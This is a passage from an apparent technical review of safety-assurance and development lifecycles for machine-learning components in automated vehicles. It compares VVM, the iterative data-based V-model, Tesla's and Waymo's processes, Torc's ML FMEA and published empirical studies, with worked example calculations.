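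At the top of VVM's V-model is a model of the ODD, made up of a set of core logical scenarios and a database of their parameters. Galbas, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper*, want this set to be as small as possible, free of overlaps and complete enough to represent the ODD. The hidden cyclist would then pass through the V like this:

1. Engineers look for factors that make traffic dangerous, such as a blocked view, and model how each one causes danger. They keep going until the known factors explain the critical situations in their data, as Neurohr (2023), in *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, describes.
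2. They identify the hazards and decide how the car should behave, taking account of traffic law and what society expects.
3. They turn this behaviour into requirements on the system and its components.
4. They test the components, the integrated system and the car on the same logical scenario, mostly in simulation and then on proving grounds and roads.
5. They compare the ODD model with recorded traffic to see whether it lacks any scenario.

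A made-up calculation shows how the second and third steps connect. Suppose the cyclist becomes visible 20 metres ahead, and the car can brake at *a* = 5 m/s² on a wet road after a reaction time *t*. A car travelling at speed *v* stops in time if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ 20 m

The car may drive at up to 43 km/h if its reaction time is half a second, but only 36 km/h if it is a full second. The scenario therefore sets both a speed limit for the planning software beside parked cars and a time limit for the cyclist detector, and a slower detector requires a lower driving speed.

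The safety argument uses the results from both sides of the V. It starts from the claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk and covers the car's behaviour at three levels: what the car must do, what engineers specified and built, and what the car does on the road. The argument has to close the gaps between these levels. In the example, it would have to show that 43 km/h is slow enough, that the detector meets its deadline, and that real cyclists appear where the scenario assumes. Galbas and colleagues provide a pattern for the argument in Goal Structuring Notation and, like Assurance 2.0, expect teams to answer possible objections.

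The decision to release the car depends on how its estimated risk compares with an accepted level. VVM's process for making this comparison is called the Risk Management Core, but Galbas and colleagues still need methods for combining the risks of many scenarios into one figure for the operational design domain (ODD).

### How far the scenarios reach

ZF simulated 100,000 concrete versions of the hidden-cyclist scenario, varying the blocked view, road grip and visibility, to compare four measures of danger. One was based on time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if both kept going.

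The choice of measure decides which cases count as critical. In the example above, a car at 50 km/h is 1.4 seconds from the cyclist's path on both dry and wet roads, so time to collision alone can't distinguish the two cases. If the car can brake at 8 m/s² on the dry road, it stops after 19 metres. On the wet road it needs 26 metres and hits the cyclist.

The number of cases also grows quickly with the number of parameters. A regular grid of 100,000 runs would allow about 46 values for each of the three parameters. Adding three more parameters at the same resolution would take ten billion runs. Dörr and colleagues report that the project identified the relevant causes of danger only for the urban junction, not for city driving as a whole.

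Evidence that the scenarios are complete depends heavily on comparing them with recorded traffic. Suppose test cars drive 100,000 kilometres and every situation fits a known scenario. If new kinds of situation turn up at random, the team can be 95% confident that they occur less than once every 33,000 kilometres. But a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 kilometres a day could still meet about three daily.

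VVM has no separate stage for training data. Galbas and colleagues treat an AI component like any other part, whose effects on function and risk must be shown, and refer to ISO/PAS 8800 for the data lifecycle. They expect the ODD to change, for example when new kinds of vehicle appear. Because they consider it economically infeasible to repeat all the safety work after each update, they propose renewing only the evidence for the affected parts. This suits a changed braking routine better than a retrained detector, whose output may change in any scenario.

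Grüttner and Jupe-Weinauer (2025), in *V&V4NGC*, present a later project that uses information from cars on the road for updates and testing throughout the product's life. They criticise today's methods for focusing on the design phase.

### The iterative data-based V-model

In *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) keep VVM's ODD at the top but replace the scenarios with datasets. They also borrow from Waymo's and Tesla's development processes. Their model is meant to work at any level, from a whole driving system to a single component. One of their examples is a lidar-based detector.

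| Design stage | What the team does | Lidar example |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Describes where the car will operate | German motorways, own speed up to 120 km/h, other traffic up to 160 km/h |
| Function-specific ODD | Specifies what the function must do there | Find objects and free space |
| Data-specific ODD | Translates this into requirements on data | Raw scans with typical sensor noise and a range of 150 metres; results ten times a second |
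| Architectural design domain; data design domain | Sets the permitted designs and, separately, the rules for creating data | Range of neural networks; sensor type and position, weather and traffic to cover, split between training and test data |
| Architecture definition; simulated dataset generation | Picks one design and, separately, creates the data | Layers and type of output; simulated laser pulses, including in fog and rain |
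| System development | Brings design and data together | Train the network on the simulated data |

The data-specific ODD is a handover point between automotive and AI experts. Ullrich and colleagues expect misunderstandings here because the two groups use different terms, and they want the translation written down. Their example gives the requirements without deriving them, but a rough check is possible. A car at 120 km/h that sees a stationary queue 150 metres ahead and reacts after half a second must brake at about 4.2 m/s², which is firm but achievable. The complete driving system needs data out to 200 metres, so another sensor has to cover the last 50.

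They also keep the rules for the data separate from the data. If the detector fails later, the team can check whether the rules were wrong or the dataset didn't meet them.

After training, the system goes through five evaluations, with an adjustment after the first:

1. System evaluation uses simulated test data. The team then records real data under the same rules and adapts the system to them, for example by training the network further on real scans. This is the system transfer stage.
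2. Transfer evaluation uses real test data.
3. Open-loop evaluation, also called silent testing or shadow mode, runs the system in a car on live input without letting it influence the driving.
4. Closed-loop evaluation lets the system influence the driving on a proving ground.
5. Field operation evaluation takes place on the road within the ODD.

Once the car is in service, the company monitors it and collects data. When a deficiency appears, the team refines the ODD and begins another cycle. If the company discovers a previously unknown and potentially catastrophic danger, the approval must be withdrawn and the process starts again from the beginning. Ullrich and colleagues see a parallel in what happened to the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars hit a pedestrian.

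### Where a failing input lies

The most useful part of the model is a rule for finding what to repair. The dataset should fill the data design domain, which should cover the data-specific ODD, which in turn should cover the relevant part of the ODD. The position of a failing input relative to these shows which of them has a gap.

Suppose a lidar detector should work in up to 20 mm of rain an hour. By mistake, the data-specific ODD goes up to only 10 mm, the data design domain to 5 mm, and the simulated scenes to 3 mm. The detector then misses a vehicle:

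| Rain at the time | Position of the input | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/h | Like many scenes in the dataset | Probably the model: choose another network from the permitted range, or widen the range |
| 4 mm/h | Inside the data design domain, but missing from the dataset | The dataset: generate the missing scenes |
| 8 mm/h | Inside the data-specific ODD, but outside the data design domain | The data design domain |
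| 15 mm/h | Inside the ODD, but outside the data-specific ODD | The data-specific ODD |
| 30 mm/h | Outside the ODD | The ODD |

A team that changes a specification must revise that stage and every stage after it. At 4 mm, the team would generate new scenes, retrain the detector and repeat the evaluations. At 15 mm, it would also have to rewrite both data specifications. This rule gives clearer guidance on where to restart than the W-model or AMLAS does, but it doesn't identify tests that the team can skip.

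The rule is harder to apply when the cause of a failure isn't a listed parameter. For example, a polished tanker might reflect the laser away from the sensor on a dry, clear day. Every listed parameter would be within its range, so an engineer following the rule would attribute the failure to the dataset or the model, although the specification should have mentioned reflective surfaces. The rule also needs enough failures to reveal a pattern. A detector that is allowed to miss 5% of vehicles will miss some in every kind of weather, so one miss at 2 mm doesn't prove that anything needs repair.

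Experts normally write operational design domains (ODDs) by hand, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) presents a method for deriving them from data. This offers one way to check the specifications. A derived ODD would describe the conditions that the data cover, which may differ from those in which the car has to work. Comparing it with the experts' version could reveal a missing condition, such as rain, before a car encounters it.

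### A sketch without a trial

Ullrich and colleagues demonstrate their model with a table that outlines the stages for a complete driving system, its perception and the lidar detector. They call the table an academic illustration, and it includes no trained network or test results. It supports the claim that the stages make sense at different levels, but provides no evidence that a team following them would build a safer detector or find faults earlier.

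The user must make the safety argument, as in the classical V-model. The user must also choose the performance measures and acceptance criteria and decide how much real data is enough. All five evaluations depend on these choices, so an unsafe system could pass them all if its developers set weak criteria. The researchers acknowledge that the process does not by itself ensure safety.

The model's developers compared it with the classical V-model, VVM, Waymo and Tesla, and found that it fully meets 16 of 18 criteria. But they chose the criteria themselves, and one of them is whether users can choose their own safety argument. VVM gets no credit for this because it supplies an argument, which may be an advantage for a team preparing to release a car.

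### The gap between simulation and the road

Both proposals rely on simulation because real tests are slow and some would be dangerous. Ullrich and colleagues add that a company without a large fleet can't collect enough data through silent testing. They also expect simulated data to reveal triggering conditions early and to help with "unknown unknowns". This is plausible for new combinations of known factors, such as fog with a low sun, but much less so for factors missing from the simulator, such as the polished tanker.

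Simulators also represent known factors imperfectly. According to Dörr and colleagues, when VVM began, neither the component models nor the simulated surroundings were realistic enough to reproduce real events reliably. Detailed sensor models can also be too slow to run in real time with the car's software. In 2024, Galbas and colleagues wrote that data on how materials reflect radar and lidar were still urgently needed, and that physical testing would always be a key part of the process.

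The transfer stage of the iterative V-model addresses this gap directly by training the model further on real scans. For safety reasons, however, the real dataset covers only part of what the simulated one covers. It may contain a slow vehicle at a safe distance, for example, but not a near-collision at 120 km/h. After this training, the earlier simulated results may no longer hold, and the next evaluation uses only real data, so it does not test near-collisions. A team should therefore repeat the simulated tests after the transfer, which the published sequence does not require.

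The team can measure the gap between simulated and real performance only in situations it can record safely. For example, a detector might find 96% of vehicles in simulated everyday traffic but 91% in matching real scenes. If it finds 94% in simulated near-collisions, the real figure might be 89%, but only if the gap is the same in both kinds of scene. Tests with soft dummy vehicles on a proving ground could check some near-collisions.

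*Investigating the Role of Simulation in the Approval Process of Automated Vehicles* (2025) considers it an open research question what role simulations should play when authorities approve a car for a particular area. It proposes using them to map the area against the car's operational design domain (ODD).

### A lifecycle for the safety argument

The argument that the iterative V-model leaves to its users needs a lifecycle too, because the car and its surroundings keep changing. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* proposes one. Most of the researchers work at TU Braunschweig, and two of them also edited VVM's position paper. They drew up six requirements from the literature and from expert judgement, including that the argument must mature through revisions, become more specific to the car, and remain under review after release. The lifecycle has three phases:

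1. Baselining provides a general argument that could apply to many vehicles, made up of reusable patterns.
2. Evolution adapts the argument to one vehicle during development. The team fills in the patterns, removes claims that don't apply and adds missing ones.
3. Continuous maintenance checks the argument against data from the road after release.

The example is an automated truck that drives between logistics centres and isn't designed for heavy snowfall. The general argument includes the claims that the truck measures the conditions correctly and recognises when it has left its ODD. During evolution, the team notices that these claims aren't enough, because the truck must also bring itself to a safe state. The team adds the missing claim to the truck's argument and corrects the general pattern, so that later projects don't start with the same gap.

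After release, the company tracks safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds. For the snowfall claim, this could be the share of heavy snowfalls that the truck fails to recognise. If the limit is 1% and the truck misses 12 out of 400, or 3%, the company has to investigate the cause. It might change the sensors, restrict the ODD and revise the argument, or conclude that the limit was wrong and adjust it.

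A company can adjust the limit, so it could make a bad result acceptable by raising it. The lifecycle calls for an analysis of the cause first but has no rule for when a higher limit is justified. The indicator also needs a data source other than the truck's own snow detector, such as weather records, since the detector can't count the snowfalls it misses.

When a detector is retrained, the failure rule shows where development has to restart, and this lifecycle's links between claims and evidence show which parts of the argument rest on the old detector's results. The team still has to decide which tests to repeat. The researchers have demonstrated their lifecycle only on this small part of an argument, and they plan to develop a complete argument for a specific ODD.

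## Development loops described by Tesla, Waymo and Torc

The iterative data-based V-model borrows from Tesla and Waymo, which both run driverless cars on public roads. None of the processes published by Tesla, Waymo and the self-driving truck developer Torc is a complete lifecycle. Tesla's is mainly a way to find data that will improve a model, while Waymo has written more about how it decides whether a new version may carry passengers. Torc's is a method for finding mistakes in the steps that produce a model.

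### Tesla's data engine

Tesla calls its loop the data engine. It starts when the company trains a model on an initial dataset and sends the model to customers' cars to run in shadow mode. Evans (2018) reports in *Tesla letter reveals how customer-owned cars test AV tech in shadow mode* that Tesla told California's vehicle authority in 2017 that hundreds of thousands of customer-owned cars were testing software this way.

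Engineers choose which recordings to collect by writing triggers, rules that make a car save a clip. A trigger might respond when the model's estimate of another car's speed jumps between two images, or when the driver brakes hard although the model has found nothing ahead. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described 221 triggers in a 2021 talk, which Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* summarises. The loop has six steps:

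1. Run the model in shadow mode.
2. Look at its predictions.
3. Adjust the triggers to collect more clips of the situations it gets wrong.
4. Turn the wrong predictions into unit tests for later versions.
5. Label similar clips and add them to the training data.
6. Retrain the model and start again.

People do part of the labelling, with help from radar recordings and neural networks too large to run in a car. After seven rounds, Tesla had a million ten-second clips containing six billion labelled objects. That is only about 2,800 hours of driving from a fleet of around a million cars, so the triggers that select clips largely determine what the model learns.

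The data requirements in this loop therefore come from mistakes that somebody has thought to look for. According to NVIDIA, Tesla trained the network on the collected clips until it made no mistakes on them, then sent it back to the cars. But perfect results on training clips are weak evidence of how the network will handle new situations, as the AMLAS example of pedestrians under umbrellas showed. The published account does not explain why seven rounds were enough. Ullrich and colleagues found no published safety argument for moving a model from shadow mode to controlling the car.

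Shadow mode hides some mistakes. For example, the software might steer slightly too far to the left, enough to move the car 5 cm a second off its line. The driver keeps the car in its lane, so the software always starts from the right position and its error looks negligible. If the software controlled the car and didn't correct itself, the car would be a metre off its line after 20 seconds.

### Tesla's process in 2026

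Tesla still used triggers to capture rare cases in late 2025, according to EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools to accelerate full self driving*. Its driving model is now a single network that turns camera video, maps and other inputs directly into steering and acceleration, according to Elluswamy (2026), *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said that cars using it drive without anyone on board in Austin, Houston and Dallas.

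Tesla also trains a simulator network on the same recordings. It generates the next images from earlier images and an action. The driving network produces actions from images, so engineers can connect the two and run new software on a scene where an older version did badly. In one example, the old version drove too close to someone walking a dog at night and the driver took over, while the new version leaves more room. Engineers can also alter a scene, for instance by making a car in the next lane cut in.

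Testing in the simulator is better than shadow mode because the scene responds to the software's actions. But the simulator was trained on the same recordings as the driving network. If those recordings contain almost no wheelchair users at night, the network may handle them badly and the simulator may depict them badly, so the test could miss the problem.

Elluswamy calls evaluation the most difficult problem in self-driving, but gives no pass mark for these simulations. Lars Moravy told a US Senate committee that Tesla had trained its driverless software on more than 6.5 billion miles of driving (*Testimony of Lars Moravy*, 2026). His testimony does not give the criterion Tesla used to decide that a car no longer needed a driver.

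Tesla has published more evidence about its supervised system, which requires a driver to watch the road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of studies supporting its application for EU approval, reports no collisions caused by the software in 793,000 miles of testing by its own engineers in eight European countries. With no collisions in that distance, Tesla can be 95% confident that such collisions happen less than once every 264,000 miles. Moravy puts the US average at one major collision every 699,000 miles, so the European test was too short to show that the software does at least as well as that average.

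Tesla's fleet comparisons cover far more miles, but they measure the software and its human supervisor together. Tesla acknowledges that the comparisons do not control for weather, time of day or traffic density. Koopman harshly criticized an earlier comparison of this kind in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, partly because the US average reflects much older cars.

### Waymo's safety determination lifecycle

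Waymo's process has its clearest rules at the point where Tesla's account has the fewest, the decision to release. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, divide the lifecycle into three stages that repeat with every major change:

1. Development: engineers specify the vehicle, the service, the ODD and the intended scale, then develop and test the system for that context.
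2. Prediction: at a readiness review, the company uses simulation, road tests and data from earlier releases to predict how one particular configuration will perform.
3. Confidence growth: after release, the company compares results on the road with the prediction and with the targets behind the approval.

The review rests on acceptance criteria, each with an indicator that Waymo can measure and a target value. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve. Six concern how the car drives:

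| Criterion | What the reviewers compare or examine |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Results in simulated conflicts that other road users cause, against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against an adjusted human rate |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars, against target rates |
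| Rules of the road | Scores on groups of scenarios and rates of violations, against targets |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | How well the tests cover situations likely to cause serious injury, and how the car performs in them |

The other six cover system safety analysis, cybersecurity, verification and validation, software bug handling, risk management and field monitoring. Several are about whether the company has finished its work. For instance, a requirement that has not passed verification needs its own risk assessment.

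Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation cycle. The expert responsible for each method reports on the new release, a committee of senior managers recommends a decision, and a safety board makes the final decision. The board also decides how to release the software. It can leave dense fog out of the ODD, cap the fleet's mileage, divide the miles among cities, or send the update to a few cars first.

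### Checking a prediction against the road

The last stage works better for common events than for rare ones. auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports Waymo's calculation that, over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that an independent study by the US insurance industry's safety institute found 81% fewer injury crashes on a smaller sample.

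These results cover many software versions, so they are weak evidence about the newest one. The 95% reduction means 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three, or one every 90 million miles. If a release were three times as dangerous as its predecessors, it would still have about a one-in-four chance of causing no serious crash during ten weeks on the road in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week. Waymo therefore has to rely on simulation and less serious events to judge a single release. Favarò and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that it would take years to reach high confidence in the crash statistics.

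Waymo also needs to decide which older results still apply after an update. The 2025 criteria let reviewers use data from earlier configurations that remain "behaviorally relevant", and how much they rely on each source may change with the size of the update. Most lifecycles don't address this question. Favarò and colleagues do, but they don't explain how to tell whether a retrained model behaves enough like the earlier one for the older results to apply.

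### How Waymo reviews its own safety case

Waymo calls its review of the safety case a Case Credibility Assessment. In one part, reviewers start from the argument and ask whether each criterion and its target are reasonable, and whether the criteria together support the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the other part, they start from the evidence and check that it comes from a sound method and covers enough situations. For a claim about pedestrians, a reviewer might accept collisions per million miles as an indicator but reject the evidence because most of the simulated encounters happen by day. Waymo also checks that its teams follow the methods.

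The people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the tests, and another reviewer checks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. The company has also cited a recent independent audit of its safety efforts, according to Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026).

An outsider could not reproduce the release decision from these documents. Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets and the design process, including how engineers decide what the training data must contain. Reviewers use judgement to combine the twelve criteria, none of which formally takes priority, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to make the release decision.

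### Waymo's learning loops

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) fills part of the gap by describing two loops that Waymo uses to improve its models. In the inner loop, the driving model practises in a simulator and learns from rewards and penalties. In the outer loop, an AI system called the Critic searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. Waymo then tests the improved model with the simulator and the Critic, and releases it only after the review described above.

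Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that feedback from passengers and local communities helps find problems. It argues that, without a good Critic, the driving model risks evaluating its own performance.

The driving model, the simulator and the Critic are not fully separate, because all three come from the same large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. If that model has never learned to recognise a new kind of delivery robot, the car might drive too close to one and the Critic might not flag it. The two similar algorithms in Radlak and colleagues' lane-keeping example had the same weakness. Passenger reports are a useful check because they do not depend on the model.

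The model in the car is a smaller one trained to imitate the large model, a technique called distillation. Like the conversion step in the W-model, distillation can lose rare abilities, so testing only the large model is not enough.

### Torc's ML FMEA

Torc concentrates on how mistakes get into a model. Its engineers worked with Bodo Seifert of the testing company TÜV Rheinland to adapt process FMEA, which the car industry uses to find weak points in manufacturing. They treat model production as a process with eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest it, validate it, preprocess it, train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it, and analyse feedback from use.

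For each step, a free template lists possible failures, their causes and a common remedy. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often the cause occurs and for how hard it is to detect. A high detection rating means that the team would probably miss the problem. The product of the ratings is the risk priority number (RPN). Torc gives no ratings, so the ones below are invented for a pedestrian detector:

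| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Collect data |
| Failure | Too little data of one kind |
| Cause | Recording cars drive mostly by day |
| Effect | The car misses a wheelchair user in the dark |
| Current control | Diverse and representative sampling |
| Severity × occurrence × detection | 10 × 5 × 6 = 300 |
| Action | Record volunteers on a closed road at night; count the images of each group before training |
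| New rating | 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 |

The severity stays at 10 because better data does not make a collision less harmful.

In 2019, the American Automotive Industry Action Group and the German VDA replaced this product in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that assigns high, medium or low priority and gives most weight to severity. Torc cites the handbook but still uses the product. The two methods agree on the wheelchair example, which would go from high to low priority under the table.

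The score and the handbook's priority rating can disagree when a dangerous failure is fairly rare. A missed pedestrian rated 10 × 4 × 3 scores 120, and so does a late warning sound rated 4 × 6 × 5, but the handbook gives the missed pedestrian high priority and the warning sound only medium.

The occurrence rating is also hard to apply to a dataset. A factory that makes thousands of parts can count its defects, but a team may collect night-time images only once and then has to guess how often such a collection goes wrong.

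Some of Torc's remedies barely address the failures they are meant to fix. For example, Torc recommends documenting data transformations to remedy inadequate feature engineering, but documenting poorly chosen features does not improve them. Torc also oddly puts deployment before validation on unseen data, so a car company would have to read "deploy" as installing the model on the target computer, not releasing it to customers. Torc's advice to stop models from learning while in operation is more useful, because each version then stays fixed long enough to test.

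Torc calls the template one part of a wider safety process and sets no release threshold. In the feedback step, Torc recommends regular retraining but does not specify which rows to rate again afterwards. If the dataset changes, the sensible minimum would be to rate every row again from data collection onwards. The paper leaves a proof of concept to a later publication, so it offers no evidence that the method finds problems a team would otherwise miss.

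### Requirements for a model without separate parts

Most of the lifecycles assume that engineers can give a learned component its own requirement, such as SMIRK's target of recognising 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. An end-to-end model may have no pedestrian detector and produce no list of pedestrians that a tester could compare with the labels. Salay and colleagues advised against such designs in 2017, and the Safety First white paper left them out. Elluswamy says Tesla now ships its driving software to 1.3 million cars.

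The argument for accepting this loss is that fixed boundaries between parts discard information. Elluswamy gives the example of a large puddle on a road with no oncoming traffic. A driver might briefly use the other lane to avoid it, but it is hard to write a rule that weighs the puddle against the lane marking in every situation. A single network can learn such judgements from many examples.

One answer to the testing problem is to have the network produce extra outputs, such as vehicles, traffic lights and road edges. Elluswamy says engineers can use these to find out why an action was wrong. That helps with debugging, but it cannot fully replace a component test, because the car's action may not depend on the extra output. Suppose a network meets 10,000 pedestrians for whom the car should slow down:

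| | Car slows | Car does not slow |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output shows the pedestrian | 9,800 | 40 |
| Extra output misses the pedestrian | 140 | 20 |

The extra output detects 98.4% of the pedestrians, which would pass a 93% requirement. But in 40 of the 60 dangerous cases, the output correctly identified the pedestrian and the car still failed to slow down, so a team would also have to set a requirement on the action.

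Waymo trains its model end to end, but the model keeps structured information about objects and roads. A separate layer in the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software justifies this caution by saying that even the largest models still hallucinate and that a car cannot undo a mistake by trying again.

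Waymo's layer gives engineers something to write requirements for, much as Salay and Czarnecki proposed an ordinary obstacle detector to limit what a learned one could do. But the layer is itself based on AI, so it needs its own data and tests. In the 2025 description, the same part of the model also generates both the path and signals for checking it. If a pedestrian is missing from both, the check may pass a dangerous path.

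Other developers set requirements at the level of the whole car's behaviour. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) presents a driving model trained without hand-coded driving rules and evaluates it in a simulation that responds to its actions. This approach fits the upper part of the V-model, where engineers already specify and test the vehicle as a whole.

The drawback is that an end-to-end network needs a much larger test. Because it mixes all its inputs, it has no separate error rate for each sensor, so developers cannot use Werling and colleagues' shortcut of combining the error rates of independent sensors.

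Developers hope to make up the difference in simulation. NVIDIA still calls safe evaluation in rare situations a critical bottleneck and offers AI-generated simulated worlds as a remedy. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the developer Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on how similarly its software drives in matching real and simulated tests. Waabi's chief executive wants companies to prove such realism before regulators rely on simulated tests. An average score could still hide large differences between real and simulated driving in the rare cases that matter most.

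### Whether retraining can replace a specification

The National Academies hold that the training examples are the specification of a learned component. On that view, a fleet that keeps adding difficult examples keeps improving the specification. Tesla's loop produces something like a list of requirements, because each wrong prediction can become a test that later versions have to pass. It can also uncover conditions that no engineer would have listed, such as the polished tanker in the lidar example.

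But somebody still has to define what counts as a mistake. Each trigger contains a small specification of one, and mistakes that set off no trigger never reach the training data. Human drivers provide one of the best signals when they take over, as in the dog-walking example. A driverless car lacks that signal, so the company needs another way to identify mistakes, such as Waymo's Critic or passenger complaints.

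A model trained on human driving also learns to break the rules that people commonly break. If many drivers roll slowly through a stop sign, more recordings measure that habit more precisely, but they cannot settle whether the car should copy it. Tesla has asked EU regulators to let its supervised software exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to keep up with traffic. In a sample of 708 recordings where the software exceeded the limit, it drove no faster than the median surrounding car in 98% of the high-speed cases. This is evidence that the software drove normally, but legislators have to decide whether normal driving is acceptable above the limit.

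Tesla argues that learned driving is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". This is true of rules about how the software reaches a decision, but rules about the result, such as a maximum speed or a full stop, apply to any car. Conventional code can enforce some of these rules whatever the network proposes. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla about the software's response to traffic signals, signs and lane markings, for which written rules already exist.

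Retraining also has no built-in stopping point. A team can correct each failure it finds for years without knowing how many remain. Elluswamy argues that training on all the data at once keeps one repair from causing another failure, and that replaying old failures catches any regressions that slip through. These methods protect the cases already on file. To estimate how often the car fails in other situations, the company needs a representative sample, and to decide whether that failure rate is acceptable, it needs a limit set beforehand.

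Writing down a rule does not guarantee that a car will follow it either. Waymo's criteria require engineers to identify the traffic laws and turn them into testable requirements, yet federal agencies are investigating its cars for driving past school buses while children were getting on or off. The law was clear enough to test against, but the cars still had to recognise a stopped school bus from every angle of approach.

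## Evidence from projects, interviews and published studies

Waymo can compare its crashes with those of human drivers, but the comparison reflects the whole company, including its sensors, maps and choice of cities, so it can't isolate the effect of the development lifecycle. There is much less evidence on development lifecycles. Researchers have counted and classified published papers, consultants have tried an adapted process in two projects, and several groups have interviewed engineers, mostly in Sweden.

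### What researchers have studied

Rabe and colleagues, who divide the work on a learned component into four phases, counted how much research each phase had attracted by 2020. They took the first 40 results from each of four digital libraries. Of these 160 papers, they kept 87 after reading titles and abstracts, and 44 after reading the papers in full. They added eight more from the reference lists.

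| Phase | Papers | No evaluation | Qualitative evaluation | Quantitative evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational domain specification | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Data orchestration and preparation | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model training | 32 | 4 | 5 | 23 |
| Model integration | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The rows add up to 60 because some of the 52 papers belong to more than one phase. In the model-training phase, 72% of the papers report measurements, compared with 25% in the other three phases combined.

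Part of the gap exists because a researcher with a new way to test a detector can run it on a public dataset and report a score, but there is no standard score for how well a written ODD matches the roads. Methods for improving datasets also often appeared in papers about something else, which did not test them separately. The search may have widened the gap. Its terms included "data" and "requirements", but also "simulation", "verification" and "testing", which favour work on finished models.

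Even the quantitative evaluations typically test one method, such as a monitor that recognises unfamiliar images. They provide no evidence that the lifecycle phases work well as a sequence.

Later reviews cover related subjects. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (2025) reviews research on combining safety work with DevOps, in which developers and operations staff work together and release small updates often. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers research on ISO 21448. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) covers methods for locating and repairing faults, which have been studied much less than testing methods. Because these reviews classify the literature differently, they do not show whether the gap between the four phases has narrowed since 2020.

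Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, take a wider view that includes standards and regulation. They conclude that safety research mostly covers simple AI systems, while the systems car developers want to use keep getting more complex. They also found that car standards paid less attention to data and the lifecycle than general AI standards did. That criticism is partly out of date because their survey appeared a month before ISO/PAS 8800. They chose their sources by expert judgement, so the survey is an informed opinion about the field rather than a count like Rabe's.

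### An adapted process in two projects

One of the few trials of a whole process comes from three consultants at ROI-EFESO in Munich. Grundstein, Burger and Schöck (2024), in *Adaptation of the Automotive Product Development Process for AI Development*, started from Automotive SPICE and made three changes to its overall structure. They put a development loop for AI beside the one for conventional software, and the two constantly exchange modules. They also added continuous monitoring after release and a final step in which the team deletes or archives its data under written rules.

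At the start, the team defines a "safe operating envelope", the range of inputs for which anyone may rely on the model. A well-trained model can handle cases that lie between its training examples, but its answers outside their range are unreliable. The team also develops several candidate models in parallel and chooses among them late. After moving the chosen model to the vehicle's computer, the team repeats the performance tests and checks that its explanation of the model's behaviour still holds. The W-model's conversion check does not include checking the explanation, which could reveal a converted model that gives the right answers for different reasons than the original.

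The consultants applied the process they had designed to an electric trailer, where a model estimates the trailer's condition, and to a battery monitor for an electric car. In their own assessment, following it increased reliability and functional safety, but they give no failure rates, figures for an earlier version or comparison with a team that worked differently.

Their list of problems is more convincing, because it counts against their own method:

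- They had no firm criteria for starting the next phase, for example for deciding that the training data were representative enough.
- They could not estimate effort or dates well. This was awkward with a carmaker as client, because carmakers schedule gate reviews, meetings on fixed dates that decide whether a project may continue.
- They had to replace a processor they had already bought, because the requirements on it changed as the models changed.
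- Their existing tools could not cope with the documentation and version control that the data needed.
- In the monitoring step, they found it extremely hard to tell when they had met a standard's requirements.

Radlak and colleagues anticipated a similar processor problem and advised involving ML engineers in the concept phase. That helps only if the engineers already know roughly which model they will use, and in this case they were deliberately keeping the choice open. A team can protect itself by choosing a faster processor than its first estimates suggest, but the extra cost recurs in every vehicle.

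Grundstein and colleagues believe that better explanations of the models would have solved most of these problems, which seems too optimistic. An explanation can save some rounds of training by showing that a model relies on the wrong signal, but a team cannot use it to work out how many cold batteries or rainy nights its dataset needs. These products were also fairly simple. A battery monitor processes a few measured quantities, whereas a pedestrian detector processes whole images, so the missing criteria should be a bigger problem for perception.

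### Requirements that stop at the data

In interviews, perception engineers described the same gap in more detail. Researchers in Gothenburg held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022 with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and a data-labelling company. They then discussed the findings with 25 people from industry at a workshop. Two papers report this one study. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) covers requirements, and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) covers data, labels and suppliers.

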